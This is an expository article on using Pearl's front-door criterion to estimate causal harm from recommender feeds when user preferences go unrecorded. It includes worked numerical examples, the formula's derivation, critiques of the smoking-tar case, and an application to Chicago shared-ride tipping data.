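# Estimating the harm recommender feeds cause from observational logs: Pearl's front-door criterion when user preferences are unobserved

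## Why engagement logs mislead about harm

A recommender feed is a list of posts, videos or articles that software selects and orders separately for each user. Researchers and regulators want to know whether such feeds harm the people who read them, for instance by leaving them distressed or more hostile to political opponents. Platforms log what each user saw and did, but comparing people in these logs who get more of the feed with people who get less can be badly misleading, because the tastes that draw a person to a feed may also affect how the person feels. The front-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995, can sometimes separate the feed's effect from the effect of taste without measuring taste. Its conditions are demanding, because the log must contain an intermediate step that carries the feed's whole effect and that taste does not directly affect.

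### What a feed does and what its log keeps

No platform can score every post for every user in the time a screen takes to load, so the software quickly gathers a pool of candidates and scores only those with a slower model, the ranker. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced this process through code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens the main timeline, the system collects about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. The ranker predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in each of fifteen ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. Filters remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

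The ranker combines its fifteen predictions into one score with a weighted sum, S = Σ w_k p_k. Here p_k is the model's estimate of the chance that the user engages in way k, and the weight w_k sets how much that kind of engagement counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from the platform's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a 1% chance of a reply counted as much as a 27% chance of a like. Weights that the platform published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0 but kept the weighted-sum formula. No term in the sum distinguishes a friendly reply from a furious one.

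According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, platforms may well have larger goals, such as keeping users happy over the years, but nobody has a good way to connect a decision about one post to a long-term result. Platforms rank by engagement instead because it consists of momentary actions, which give the system feedback on every post it shows.

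An engagement log is a by-product of running a feed. *Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026) introduced one of the fuller public examples, which covers three days of the Chinese news feed Toutiao. It contains every item the feed showed, ranking information from each stage of the pipeline, a sample of candidates that users never saw, and clicks, likes and comments. The short-video log in *VK-LSVD* (2026) adds watch time, capped at 255 seconds, and whether the user found the video in the feed or through search. Logs often contain less information than they seem to. Strictly, an impression is an item's appearance on the user's screen, but the news-platform records in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) list what the system made available, with no check that anyone scrolled that far.

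None of these fields measures harm. X's documentation for its current ranking code (2026) lists the fifteen actions that the model predicts, and the nearest to harm are "not interested", block, mute and report. A user who reads hostile posts for an hour and goes to bed miserable, but presses none of those buttons, leaves a record of high engagement. The 2025 code does contain a counter for how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, but it is off by default and would not record how those posts made the viewer feel. Researchers who want a harm outcome usually have to ask people. For example, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of 4,965 users of the platform, taken before and after a seven-week study, that asked about partisanship, feelings towards both parties and satisfaction with life.

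Even if a platform joined a good survey to its log, the exposure data would still be a problem because exposures weren't assigned at random. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that whether an item appears, how high it ranks and who sees it depend on the recommender's earlier estimate of its appeal. A click rate therefore mixes the item's appeal with the system's past decisions about it. A distress rate among people who saw hostile posts has the same problem, because the system selected those people, or they chose to use it, for reasons that may be related to distress.

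### Cause as intervention

Pearl's framework defines a cause by what would happen under an intervention. Let X be the treatment, the variable whose effect we want to know. In the running example, X = 1 means that a user chooses the algorithmic feed, and X = 0 means that they choose the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Let Y = 1 mean that the user is distressed. The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the rate of distress among users who chose the algorithmic feed, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the rate that would result if someone put every user on that feed, regardless of what each would have chosen. The average effect of the feed is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Identification means showing that the available kind of data is enough to compute such a quantity under stated assumptions.

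A causal diagram makes the assumptions explicit. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The running example has four variables:

X → M → Y, with U → X and U → Y

M, here heavy exposure to hostile posts, is a mediator, a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome. U is the user's preferences, here a strong taste for conflict, which the log does not record. Because U affects both the choice of feed (X) and distress (Y), it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. The route X ← U → Y is a back-door path, a non-causal connection that starts with an arrow into the treatment. The do-operator represents setting X from outside, so it removes every arrow into X, including the one from U that creates the back-door path.

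*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) includes the same hidden variable in its diagram of a general recommender. A user's true preferences, which are unobserved, drive the user's feedback. Past feedback enters the training data, and the training data determine the next recommendations. Preferences therefore affect both what users see and how they react to it.

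Colliders also cause trouble in practice. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting on it creates an association between them. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a click, which depends on the user's taste and the item's popularity. An obscure item that was clicked probably suited the user, so taste and popularity become negatively related among clicked items even if they are unrelated overall. (The survey says that selecting on a collider yields the correct correlation, but the standard result is the opposite.) In the running example, distress is a collider because hostile exposure and taste both contribute to it. An analyst who studied only distressed users of one feed would find that those with less hostile exposure more often had the taste for conflict, but this would be an artefact of how the sample was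 selected.

### The running example in numbers

Half of all users have the strong taste for conflict (U = 1). Of these, 80% choose the algorithmic feed, against 20% of everyone else. Heavy hostile exposure has probability 0.6 under the algorithmic feed and 0.2 under the chronological one, and the example assumes that taste makes no further difference to exposure once the user has picked a feed. The probability of distress is 0.10 + 0.10M + 0.30U. Hostile posts therefore do some damage, and the taste for conflict goes with a good deal more distress for reasons unrelated to the feed. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and they produce four groups of users:

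| Taste for conflict | Feed | Share of all users | Heavy hostile exposure | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Algorithmic | 40% | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Strong | Chronological | 10% | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Not strong | Algorithmic | 10% | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Not strong | Chronological | 40% | 0.2 | 0.12 |

An analyst who cannot observe taste can only compare users by feed. On the algorithmic feed, four in five users have the taste for conflict, so the distress rate is 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.40. On the chronological feed, only one in five does, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.18. The naive estimate, which is the difference in distress rates between treated and untreated users, is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22.

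The true effect is much smaller. Moving a user to the algorithmic feed raises the chance of heavy hostile exposure by 0.4, and such exposure raises the chance of distress by 0.10, so the feed raises the chance of distress by 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The table shows the same difference within each taste group (0.46 − 0.42, and 0.16 − 0.12). The remaining 0.18 of the naive estimate comes entirely from differences in who uses each feed. The share of users in the higher-risk taste group differs by 60 percentage points between the feeds, and the chance of distress is 0.30 higher in that group, which gives 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. A regulator who relied on the naive estimate would overstate the feed's harm more than fivefold, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

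Users of real feeds also self-select, though not necessarily in the direction the example assumes. Before Gauthier and colleagues assigned anyone to a feed, 76% of their participants were on the algorithmic one, the platform's default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one. The switchers were slightly older and more often college-educated (63% against 56%), used the platform more frequently, and turned to it more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues write that the initial setting "may reflect individual preferences" and that traits such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to its content. If the people who opt out of the algorithm are the most prone to distress, a naive comparison will make the algorithmic feed look safer than it is.

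### Adjusting for what the log does record

If the log contained taste, the repair would be simple: compare the feeds within each taste group, then average over the groups in proportion to their share of the whole population. This is back-door adjustment. For a set of recorded covariates W, its formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(w)

and it is valid when W blocks every back-door path from X to Y and includes nothing that the treatment itself affects. With U in the place of W, the example gives 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.31 for the algorithmic feed and 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.27 for the chronological one, a difference of 0.04. The naive estimate went wrong by weighting the taste groups 80 to 20 on one side and 20 to 80 on the other.

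Logs don't record a user's taste for conflict directly, only traces of it, such as follows and past clicks. Adjusting for these traces can leave a large bias even when they are fairly accurate. Suppose W records whether someone followed many combative accounts before choosing a feed, and it matches the person's taste for 80% of users, with errors at random. Among people who followed many such accounts, 94% of those on the algorithmic feed have the taste for conflict, against 50% of those on the chronological feed. Among people who did not, the shares are 50% and 6%. Adjusting for W narrows the gap in taste between the feeds from 60 percentage points to 44, but the adjusted estimate is still about 0.17. If W matched taste for 95% of users, the estimate would fall to about 0.09, still more than double the true effect.

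Adjusting for more covariates helps to the extent that they capture taste, but follows and clicks from after the choice of feed may be results of the feed. Adjusting for them can remove part of the effect or, where they are colliders, open new non-causal paths. Fine-grained adjustment also makes it harder to satisfy overlap, the requirement that each group of similar users contain people on both feeds. An analyst cannot detect incomplete adjustment from the records of X, W and Y alone, because the same estimate of 0.17 could mostly reflect taste or could come from a feed that really does raise distress by 0.17.

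### Confounding that the platform creates for itself

Unlike the user's choices, the ranker's choices are made by software from inputs that the platform holds. A platform that wanted to estimate the effect of showing a particular item could therefore, in principle, adjust for everything behind the decision. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) accept this principle but argue that ordinary engineering prevents the adjustment. They work at the advertising company Criteo, and the outcome they study is clicks, not harm.

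Take a recommendation a, a click c, and two recorded features of the user, x1 and x2, both of which affect clicking. As long as the ranker uses only x1, a click model can safely ignore x2, because x2 has no influence on what the user sees beyond its relation to x1. Once the ranker uses x2 as well, the back-door path a ← x2 → c opens, and the effect of the recommendation for users with a given x1 becomes

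P(c | do(a), x1) = Σ_x2 P(c | a, x1, x2) P(x2 | x1)

A model that predicts c from a and x1 alone no longer estimates this quantity. Although the database contains x2, leaving it out of the model has the same effect as if it were an unobserved preference.

In the paper's example, a team recommends items at random on Day 0, then uses that log to fit a model on x1, which it deploys on Day 1. That evening it adds x2, and the better model runs on Day 2. The team then decides that x2 is not worth the engineering effort and refits the x1-only model to Day 2's log. The same procedure worked on Day 0's log, but Day 2's log comes from a ranker that used x2, and on Day 3 the refitted model picks the wrong item for some users. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate dipped on Day 3 and recovered on Day 4, when the training data again came from a ranker that used only x1.

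The confounding does not always go away with time. If a company runs an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions of its system) between a model with x2 and one without, and retrains both on their pooled log, the model without x2 stays confounded for as long as the test runs. Even a randomised test can then make the model with x2 look better than it is. Training each version on its own log removes this bias but shrinks the sample. A similar problem can arise when one team builds a click model and another builds a sales model with different features, because each model leaves out something that influenced the log.

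The simulations show that the mechanism works, but they don't show that it is common. Merkov and colleagues concede in an appendix that the word "pervasive" is informed speculation, because companies seldom publish how they retrain their models. For harm research, the argument matters most to people whose logs omit the ranker's inputs, because an outside analyst can hardly adjust for undisclosed inputs. The 2023 ranker that Li and Gao describe took several thousand features per post. Bekavac and Mayer list thirteen components that the 2025 code needs but the release omits, including the ranking model itself and the working values of its thirty weights.

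A platform that kept every one of those features and adjusted for them would account for the ranker's part of the confounding. It would still not know why one user chose the algorithmic feed and another avoided it. That choice depended on the users' tastes, which were never an input to the ranker, so logging the ranker's inputs would not capture them.

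## The front-door formula, step by step

The front-door criterion handles unrecorded tastes by splitting the feed's effect on distress into two links, one from the choice of feed to hostile exposure and one from hostile exposure to distress. Under the right conditions, we can estimate each link from the log without data on taste, then multiply along the chain to get the whole effect.

### The three conditions

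The diagram of the running example is X → M → Y, with U → X and U → Y. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proved that the effect of X on Y is identifiable in such a diagram, even though U is unobserved, if M meets three conditions:

1. Full mediation. Every directed path from X to Y passes through M. The feed affects distress only by changing how many hostile posts people see, so there is no arrow from X straight to Y and no detour through some other variable.
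2. No confounding of feed and exposure. There is no open back-door path from X to M, so nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of feed and the amount of hostile exposure.
3. No confounding of exposure and distress within a feed. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y, so that among users of the same feed, nothing unrecorded influences both exposure and distress.

The arrows missing from the diagram matter most here. An arrow from taste to exposure (U → M) would violate conditions 2 and 3, because it would open the back-door paths X ← U → M and M ← U → Y.

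Many economists prefer to write such assumptions as potential outcomes, the values that a variable would take for one person under different settings. Let M(x) be the exposure a user would have on feed x, and Y(m, x) the distress the same user would have with exposure m on feed x. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, restate Pearl's conditions in this notation:

1. Y(m, 1) = Y(m, 0) for each value of m. At a fixed level of exposure, switching feeds would not change anyone's distress.
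2. M(1) and M(0) are independent of X. People who chose different feeds would have had the same pattern of exposure if they had all been on the same one.
3. E[Y(m, x) | M, X = x] = E[Y(m, x) | X = x]. Among users of one feed, those who happened to see many hostile posts are no more prone to distress, on average, than those who did not.

*Front-Door Reducibility* (Mao and Little, 2025) emphasises that M can be a set of variables instead of a single one. Together, the variables must intercept every path from X to Y, which is easier than finding one variable that does so, but every variable in the set must be free of confounding.

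### Deriving the formula

The derivation has three moves, and each depends on particular conditions.

The first move goes from X to M. The only path from X to M that starts with an arrow into X is X ← U → Y ← M. Y is a collider on this path, so the path stays blocked as long as the analyst does not select users by their distress. By condition 2 there is no other such path, and therefore

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

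If everyone were put on the algorithmic feed, the share of users with heavy hostile exposure would be the same as it is among those already on it.

The second move goes from M to Y. Exposed and unexposed users differ in taste, because exposed users are more often on the algorithmic feed and people with a taste for conflict tend to choose that feed. The back-door path is M ← X ← U → Y. It runs through X, which the log records, so by condition 3 an analyst can block it by comparing users of the same feed. This is ordinary back-door adjustment, with M as the treatment and X as the covariate:

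P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The weights are the feeds' shares among all users, P(x′), and not their shares among users with exposure m. Setting exposure from outside cannot change a choice of feed that came before it, so P(x′ | do(m)) = P(x′). (The appendix of Bellemare and colleagues' paper credits this step to full mediation, but it needs only the fact that M is an effect of X and not a cause.)

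The third move joins the links. The ordinary rules of probability give

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | m, do(x)) P(m | do(x))

The first move has already supplied P(m | do(x)). As for the other factor, once someone sets the feed from outside, taste no longer influences the feed, and by condition 3 no back-door path between M and Y remains open. Observing exposure m is then as good as setting it, so P(y | m, do(x)) = P(y | do(m), do(x)). By full mediation, the feed makes no further difference to distress once exposure is set, which leaves P(y | do(m)), the result of the second move. Substituting both results gives the front-door formula:

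P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The symbols x and x′ both stand for feeds. The feed that the imagined intervention imposes is x, and it affects only the distribution of exposure. The symbol x′ ranges over the feeds that people actually chose, and averaging over it removes confounding from the effect of exposure. Using x in both places gives Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | x, m), which equals P(y | x), the uncorrected distress rate.

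It may seem odd that a formula without U can correct for U. Within one feed, exposed and unexposed users have the same mix of tastes, so the distress rate in each cell of the data reflects that feed's mix:

P(y | x′, m) = Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u | x′)

Averaging these rates over the feeds with weights P(x′) combines the mix of tastes among each feed's users into the mix for the whole population, P(u). The result, Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u), is what the analyst would have got by adjusting for taste if the log had recorded taste.

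### The calculation in the running example

An analyst who joined the log to a survey of distress would see four groups of users, with no column for taste:

| Feed chosen | Heavy hostile exposure | Share of all users | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 30% | 0.44 |
| Algorithmic | No | 20% | 0.34 |
| Chronological | Yes | 10% | 0.26 |
| Chronological | No | 40% | 0.16 |

The distress rates come from the example's distress equation and each feed's mix of tastes. For exposed users, the rate is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.44 on the algorithmic feed and 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.26 on the chronological feed.

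For the first link, the analyst calculates the exposure rates from the table as 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 on the algorithmic feed and 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 on the chronological feed.

For the second link, the analyst averages the distress rates over the two feeds, weighting each by 0.5 because half of all users chose each feed. The average is 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.35 with heavy exposure and 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.25 without it. Heavy exposure therefore raises the probability of distress by 0.10, which matches the effect built into the example.

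Joining the links gives the distress rate under each intervention:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.31

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.27

The two rates differ by 0.04, which is the true effect, whereas the naive estimate was 0.22. Adjusting for taste itself gave the same two rates.

Holding the feed fixed in the second link is essential. Three-quarters of exposed users are on the algorithmic feed but only a third of unexposed users are, so comparing all exposed users with all unexposed users would give distress rates of 0.395 and 0.22. Exposure would seem to raise distress by 0.175 instead of 0.10, and the estimated effect of the feed would be 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.07, nearly double the true effect.

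### Smoking, tar and cancer

Pearl illustrates the formula with smoking (X), lung cancer (Y) and tar deposits in the lungs (M). The unobserved variable U is a genotype that, according to some, causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the genotype does not directly affect tar, the formula gives the effect of smoking on cancer even if nobody has measured the genotype.

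In *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, Khamseh (2024) works through this case using invented figures from a textbook by Pearl. Half of the 800 people smoke. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Among smokers, 15% of those with tar and 10% of those without it have cancer. Among non-smokers, the rates are 95% and 90%. Overall, about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have cancer, so smoking appears protective. The front-door calculation gives 0.5475 − 0.5025 = 0.045, a small harmful effect. Confounding can therefore reverse the sign of an estimate as well as inflate it, and the formula corrects for both if its conditions hold.

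These conditions may not hold for tar. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019), the economist Guido Imbens lists three concerns that the statistician David Freedman raised: the genotype might affect tar deposits, smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar, and nobody can measure tar accurately in the lungs of living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace could both deposit tar and cause cancer, even if it is unrelated to whether a person smokes. This would break condition 3, because the path from tar through the workplace to cancer does not pass through smoking, so comparing smokers with smokers would leave it open. In a feed, a week of frightening news could break the condition in the same way by filling the timeline with hostile posts and also distressing people who never read them.

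Imbens's larger complaint is that people who use the tar example do not defend its assumptions. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie answered Freedman's criticism by deferring to cancer specialists. Imbens argues that if nobody will defend the favourite example, it is hard to believe that many credible ones exist. He quotes David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who commented on Pearl's paper in 1995 that cases where one could confidently rule out a direct effect of U on the mediator "seem likely to be exceptional". In his reply, *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (Pearl, 2020), Pearl saw "much truth" in the observation that work based on causal diagrams had given economists few empirical examples. He attributed the shortage to economists' hostility to diagrams and did not return to the tar example.

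The objections are about whether the conditions hold for lungs, not about the proof, and Imbens has the stronger argument on that question. Researchers have since tried the method on cases where they know more about the mediator. In *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025) describe a study of mobile stroke units in which nobody had recorded how staff decided whether a patient should wait for the unit. The mediator was the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment. The claim that care affects recovery only through that delay is at least specific enough for a stroke doctor to dispute, and a front-door study of a feed needs equally specific claims.

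### The linear version

With linear relationships, the formula reduces to two regressions:

M = κ + γX + error

Y = λ + δM + φX + error

The effect of X on Y is then the product γδ. Pearl gave a version of this result in 1995. In the running example, γ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and δ = 0.10, so the effect is 0.04.

In the example, the coefficient φ is 0.18 even though the feed affects distress only through hostile posts. Because X is related to taste, φ picks up the part of distress that taste explains, and 0.18 is exactly the amount by which the naive estimate exceeds the truth. Chen (2024), in *The Front-door Criterion in the Potential Outcome Framework*, expects this coefficient to approach zero when M is the only route from X to Y, but that is wrong whenever X and Y are confounded, which is the situation the method is designed for. Bellemare and colleagues simulated 100,000 observations with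 a true effect of 0.25. Regressing Y on X alone gave 0.454, while the front-door product was 0.254. The coefficient on X in the second regression was 0.200 even though the simulation had no direct effect, and it vanished only when they added the hidden confounder to the regression.

Given the three conditions, the product is valid if the averages E(M | X) and E(Y | M, X) are both linear. When X and M each take only two values, the first average is always linear. The second is linear if exposure changes the probability of distress by the same amount on both feeds, but the amounts can easily differ. Suppose that hostile posts raise the probability of distress by only 0.05 among people who enjoy conflict but by 0.20 among everyone else. Exposure then raises it by 0.08 among users of the algorithmic feed, most of whom enjoy conflict, and by 0.17 among users of the chronological feed. The front-door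 formula averages these differences, weighting each feed by its share of users, and gives 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.050, which is correct. A regression with a single δ gives more weight to the feed on which exposure varies more, here the algorithmic one, and the product is about 0.046. The error is small here, and an analyst can remove it by letting δ differ between feeds and averaging the two values with weights P(x′).

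Chen also points out that the product fails when a feed raises exposure for some people and lowers it for others, and the two groups differ in how much exposure harms them. A flexible regression does not fix this, because a trait that affects both how much hostility people see and how they react to it is a common cause of M and Y. Unless the log records that trait, condition 3 fails.

### Adding recorded covariates

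Some common causes of exposure and distress are in the log. A person who follows many combative accounts will probably see more hostile posts on either feed, and may be more distressed for other reasons. The conditional version of the formula deals with these by applying the front-door calculation to users with the same recorded covariates W and then averaging over W:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m | x, w) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m, w) P(x′ | w)

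The inner weights are now P(x′ | w), the share of users with covariates w who have feed x′. As in any adjustment, W should include only facts from before the choice of feed.

Breum and colleagues state the conditions for this version directly in terms of U. Exposure must be independent of U given the feed and W, and distress must be independent of the feed given U, exposure and W. The first condition fails if, among people on the same feed with the same follows and past clicks, those with a taste for conflict still see more hostile posts.

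Back-door adjustment would require W to capture everything about taste that affects both the choice of feed and distress. Front-door adjustment only requires W to account for confounding between X and M, and between M and Y among users of the same feed. Unrecorded taste can still influence both the choice of feed and distress, as long as it does not directly influence exposure.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, where a recorded variable C affected the treatment, mediator and outcome, and a hidden variable still affected the treatment and outcome. The true effect was again 0.25. A regression of Y on X that controlled for C gave 0.452. With C in both front-door regressions, the product was 0.251. Leaving C out of both would have given about 0.31, calculated from the simulation's equations.

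### Overlap, and whose effect the estimate describes

The formula contains a distress rate for every combination of feed and exposure, so every combination has to occur in the data. If the analysis uses W, every combination has to occur among users with each value of W. Bellemare and colleagues call this the full-support requirement. An analyst can check this requirement, unlike the three conditions, by counting users.

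Some definitions of the mediator guarantee an empty cell. If M = 1 meant heavy exposure to hostile posts from strangers, users of the chronological feed would never have M = 1, because that feed shows only followed accounts. No data could then show how distressed those users would be with such exposure, so we could not estimate the average effect over all users.

The log would still be enough to identify the effect on the treated, which is the average effect among those who chose the algorithmic feed:

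E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1]

Here Y(x) is the distress a user would have on feed x. When the three conditions hold, this equals

Σ_m E(Y | X = 1, m) [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

The only distress rates in this expression belong to users of the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed contributes nothing but its distribution of exposure, and if its users never have M = 1, the expression simplifies to

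P(M = 1 | X = 1) × [E(Y | X = 1, M = 1) − E(Y | X = 1, M = 0)]

With covariates W, the analyst computes this for each value of W and averages the results over the distribution of W among users of the algorithmic feed.

Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, explain the logic using job training, where only people who sign up can attend and some who sign up never do. The usual comparison is between people who signed up and people who did not. The front-door estimate instead compares people who signed up and attended with people who signed up but did not attend, then multiplies the difference by the attendance rate. Similarly, unexposed users of the algorithmic feed are used to estimate what would have happened to its exposed users on the chronological feed. If chronological-feed users in the running example had no exposure and everything else stayed the same,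 the front-door estimate of the effect on the treated would be 0.6 × (0.44 − 0.34) = 0.06, which is correct, while the naive estimate would be 0.24.

The average effect and the effect on the treated are equal here only because exposure harms everyone equally. If exposure raised distress by 0.05 among people who enjoy conflict and 0.20 among everyone else, as in the earlier variation, the effect on the treated would be 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. The effect on those who chose the chronological feed would be 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.102, and the average over all users would be 0.075. A regulator who wants to know how much the feed harms its current users needs the 0.048 figure. That figure would badly understate the harm to the remaining users if a platform abolished the chronological option, because the people most vulnerable to hostile posts are the ones who have avoided them.

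If everyone on the algorithmic feed had heavy exposure but only some people on the chronological feed did, the effect would be identifiable from the log only for those who chose the chronological feed.

### Where the information comes from

The method depends on differences in exposure among people who chose the same feed. In the running example, 40% of algorithmic-feed users did not have heavy exposure, and 20% of chronological-feed users did. All the evidence about the harm of hostile posts comes from comparing these people with others on the same feed. If everyone on the algorithmic feed had heavy exposure and nobody on the chronological feed did, M would always equal X. There would be no estimate, because an analyst could not separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the tastes behind the choice of feed.

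The conditions require that something other than taste caused those differences in exposure. It might be the hour at which someone opened the app, which accounts were arguing that day, or an arbitrary choice by the ranker between posts with nearly equal scores. Bellemare and colleagues note that Pearl, in a 1993 report, called M an "exogenously-disturbed mediator", meaning one that outside influences raise or lower. If the ranker instead gave hostile posts to the users who liked them, exposure would still vary within each feed, but comparing exposed with unexposed users would again mean comparing people with different tastes.

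## Two uses on platform data: shared rides and product recommendations

Researchers have looked for such a mediator in two kinds of platform data. In a study of ride-hailing, an algorithm decides whether the mediator happens. In work on product and video recommenders, the mediator is usually a user's click or something the model computes from the user's behaviour. The case for the mediator is stronger in the ride-hailing study, but that study's main conclusion depends on an assumption that its data cannot test.

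### Shared rides in Chicago

In 2019, Uber and Lyft riders in Chicago could order a solo ride or, for less money, authorise the app to pick up other passengers on the way. Many drivers believed shared rides brought lower tips. Bellemare and colleagues asked whether the choice to share lowers tips, or whether people who choose the cheaper service would tip little anyway. The treatment X is authorising a shared ride, the mediator M is actually sharing the car with another paying passenger, and the outcome Y is whether the rider tips. The unrecorded confounder U is frugality, which attracts people to cheap rides and lowers their tips.

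The city publishes a record of every trip, and the study uses 95.7 million of them:

| Type of ride | Rides (millions) | Riders who tipped | Average tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo ride ordered | 77.0 | 20.4% | $0.59 |
| Sharing authorised, no match found | 5.6 | 9.2% | $0.19 |
| Sharing authorised and ride shared | 13.1 | 8.6% | $0.18 |

Riders who authorised sharing tipped less than half as often as those who ordered a solo ride. Among those who authorised it, however, having a stranger in the car changed the tipping rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the gap was already present among riders who authorised sharing but rode alone, even though they got much the same ride as a solo customer.

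Nobody shares a ride without authorising it, so the data identify only the effect on the treated. With no control variables, the estimate is the match rate multiplied by the effect of a match, or 0.70 × −0.0057 = −0.0040, compared with a naive estimate of −0.117.

This simple calculation assumes that matches are unrelated to anything else that affects tips, which is not quite true. When a baseball game ends at Wrigley Field, thousands of people request rides at once, which makes matches more likely and trips slower. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compare rides from the same area of the city to the same destination area in the same two-hour slot of the same day. With 77 areas and 4,380 slots, almost 26 million combinations of origin, destination and slot are possible. Many contain no rides, and the rest average about ten. They also control for the full fare, because Americans usually tip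 a percentage of the bill.

The case for the mediator rests on how the app matches riders. According to Uber's terms of use, matching depends on "time of day, request volumes, and driver supply", none of which is a trait of the rider. If two people authorised sharing on the same route, in the same two hours and at the same fare, each one's match depended on whether a stranger wanted a similar trip at that moment. Frugality affects the decision to authorise sharing, but it has no obvious way to affect whether the rider is then matched.

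With these controls, the naive estimate is −0.0628, so authorising a shared ride appears to lower the chance of a tip by 6.3 percentage points. In the front-door regressions, authorising raises the chance of sharing by 0.6769, and sharing lowers the chance of a tip by 0.0115. The front-door estimate is the product, −0.0078, or a fall of about 0.8 percentage points. The paper's text describes the two effects as falls of 6.8% and 0.84%, but those figures are elasticities, which also depend on how common authorised rides are. The naive estimate is equivalent to a loss of 14 cents per ride, and the front-door estimate to a loss of less than one cent.

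Leaving X out of the second regression makes the estimate here about five times as large (−0.0403). The same mistake nearly doubled the estimate in the running example.

### How much of the gap is selection?

The second regression, which controls for M, gives a coefficient of −0.0550 on X. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that selection explains most of the gap in tipping: frugal people choose shared rides and also tip less. This is plausible, but it follows from the numbers only if authorising a shared ride affects tips solely through actual sharing.

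The arithmetic would look the same if that assumption were false. In linear regressions on the same rides, the naive coefficient always equals the front-door product plus the coefficient on X after controlling for the mediator, here −0.0078 − 0.0550 = −0.0628. Everyone in Chicago might be equally generous, but people who authorise sharing might come to think of the trip as a budget service and tip less often, whether or not anyone joins them. If this lowered the tipping rate by 5.5 percentage points, the regressions would produce the same coefficients. The true effect of authorising would then be −0.0628, and the front-door estimate would miss about seven-eighths of it.

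The leftover coefficient is about seven times the front-door estimate, so if even a seventh of it were a direct effect, the true effect would be twice the published one. A longer wait for pickup could cause such a direct effect, as could annoyance at having agreed to a detour, even if no detour happened.

Authorising a shared ride gets the rider a lower fare, which may also affect the tip. Bellemare and colleagues control for the fare, treating it as a cause of the rider's choice because the app displays both prices before the rider picks one. Controlling for the fare removes any effect of the lower price on tips, so −0.0078 is at best the effect of authorising a shared ride at a given fare.

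The paper's appendices show how the estimates change with the controls:

| Controls | Naive estimate | Effect of X on M | Effect of M on Y | Front-door estimate | Left on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1167 | 0.7001 | −0.0057 | −0.0040 | −0.1127 |
| Fare only | −0.0982 | 0.7015 | −0.0081 | −0.0057 | −0.0926 |
| Route and time only | −0.0812 | 0.7005 | −0.0202 | −0.0141 | −0.0671 |
| Both | −0.0628 | 0.6769 | −0.0115 | −0.0078 | −0.0550 |

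Every front-door estimate is far below the naive estimate beside it, which is reassuring. The last two rows are less reassuring, because controlling for fare nearly halves the effect of M on Y. The effect should barely change if matching were random within each cell and had no effect on the fare. To explain the change, matched rides must have been about $1.80 cheaper than unmatched authorised rides in the same cell (the coefficient changes by 0.0087, which we divide by 0.0049, the increase in the chance of a tip for each extra dollar of fare).

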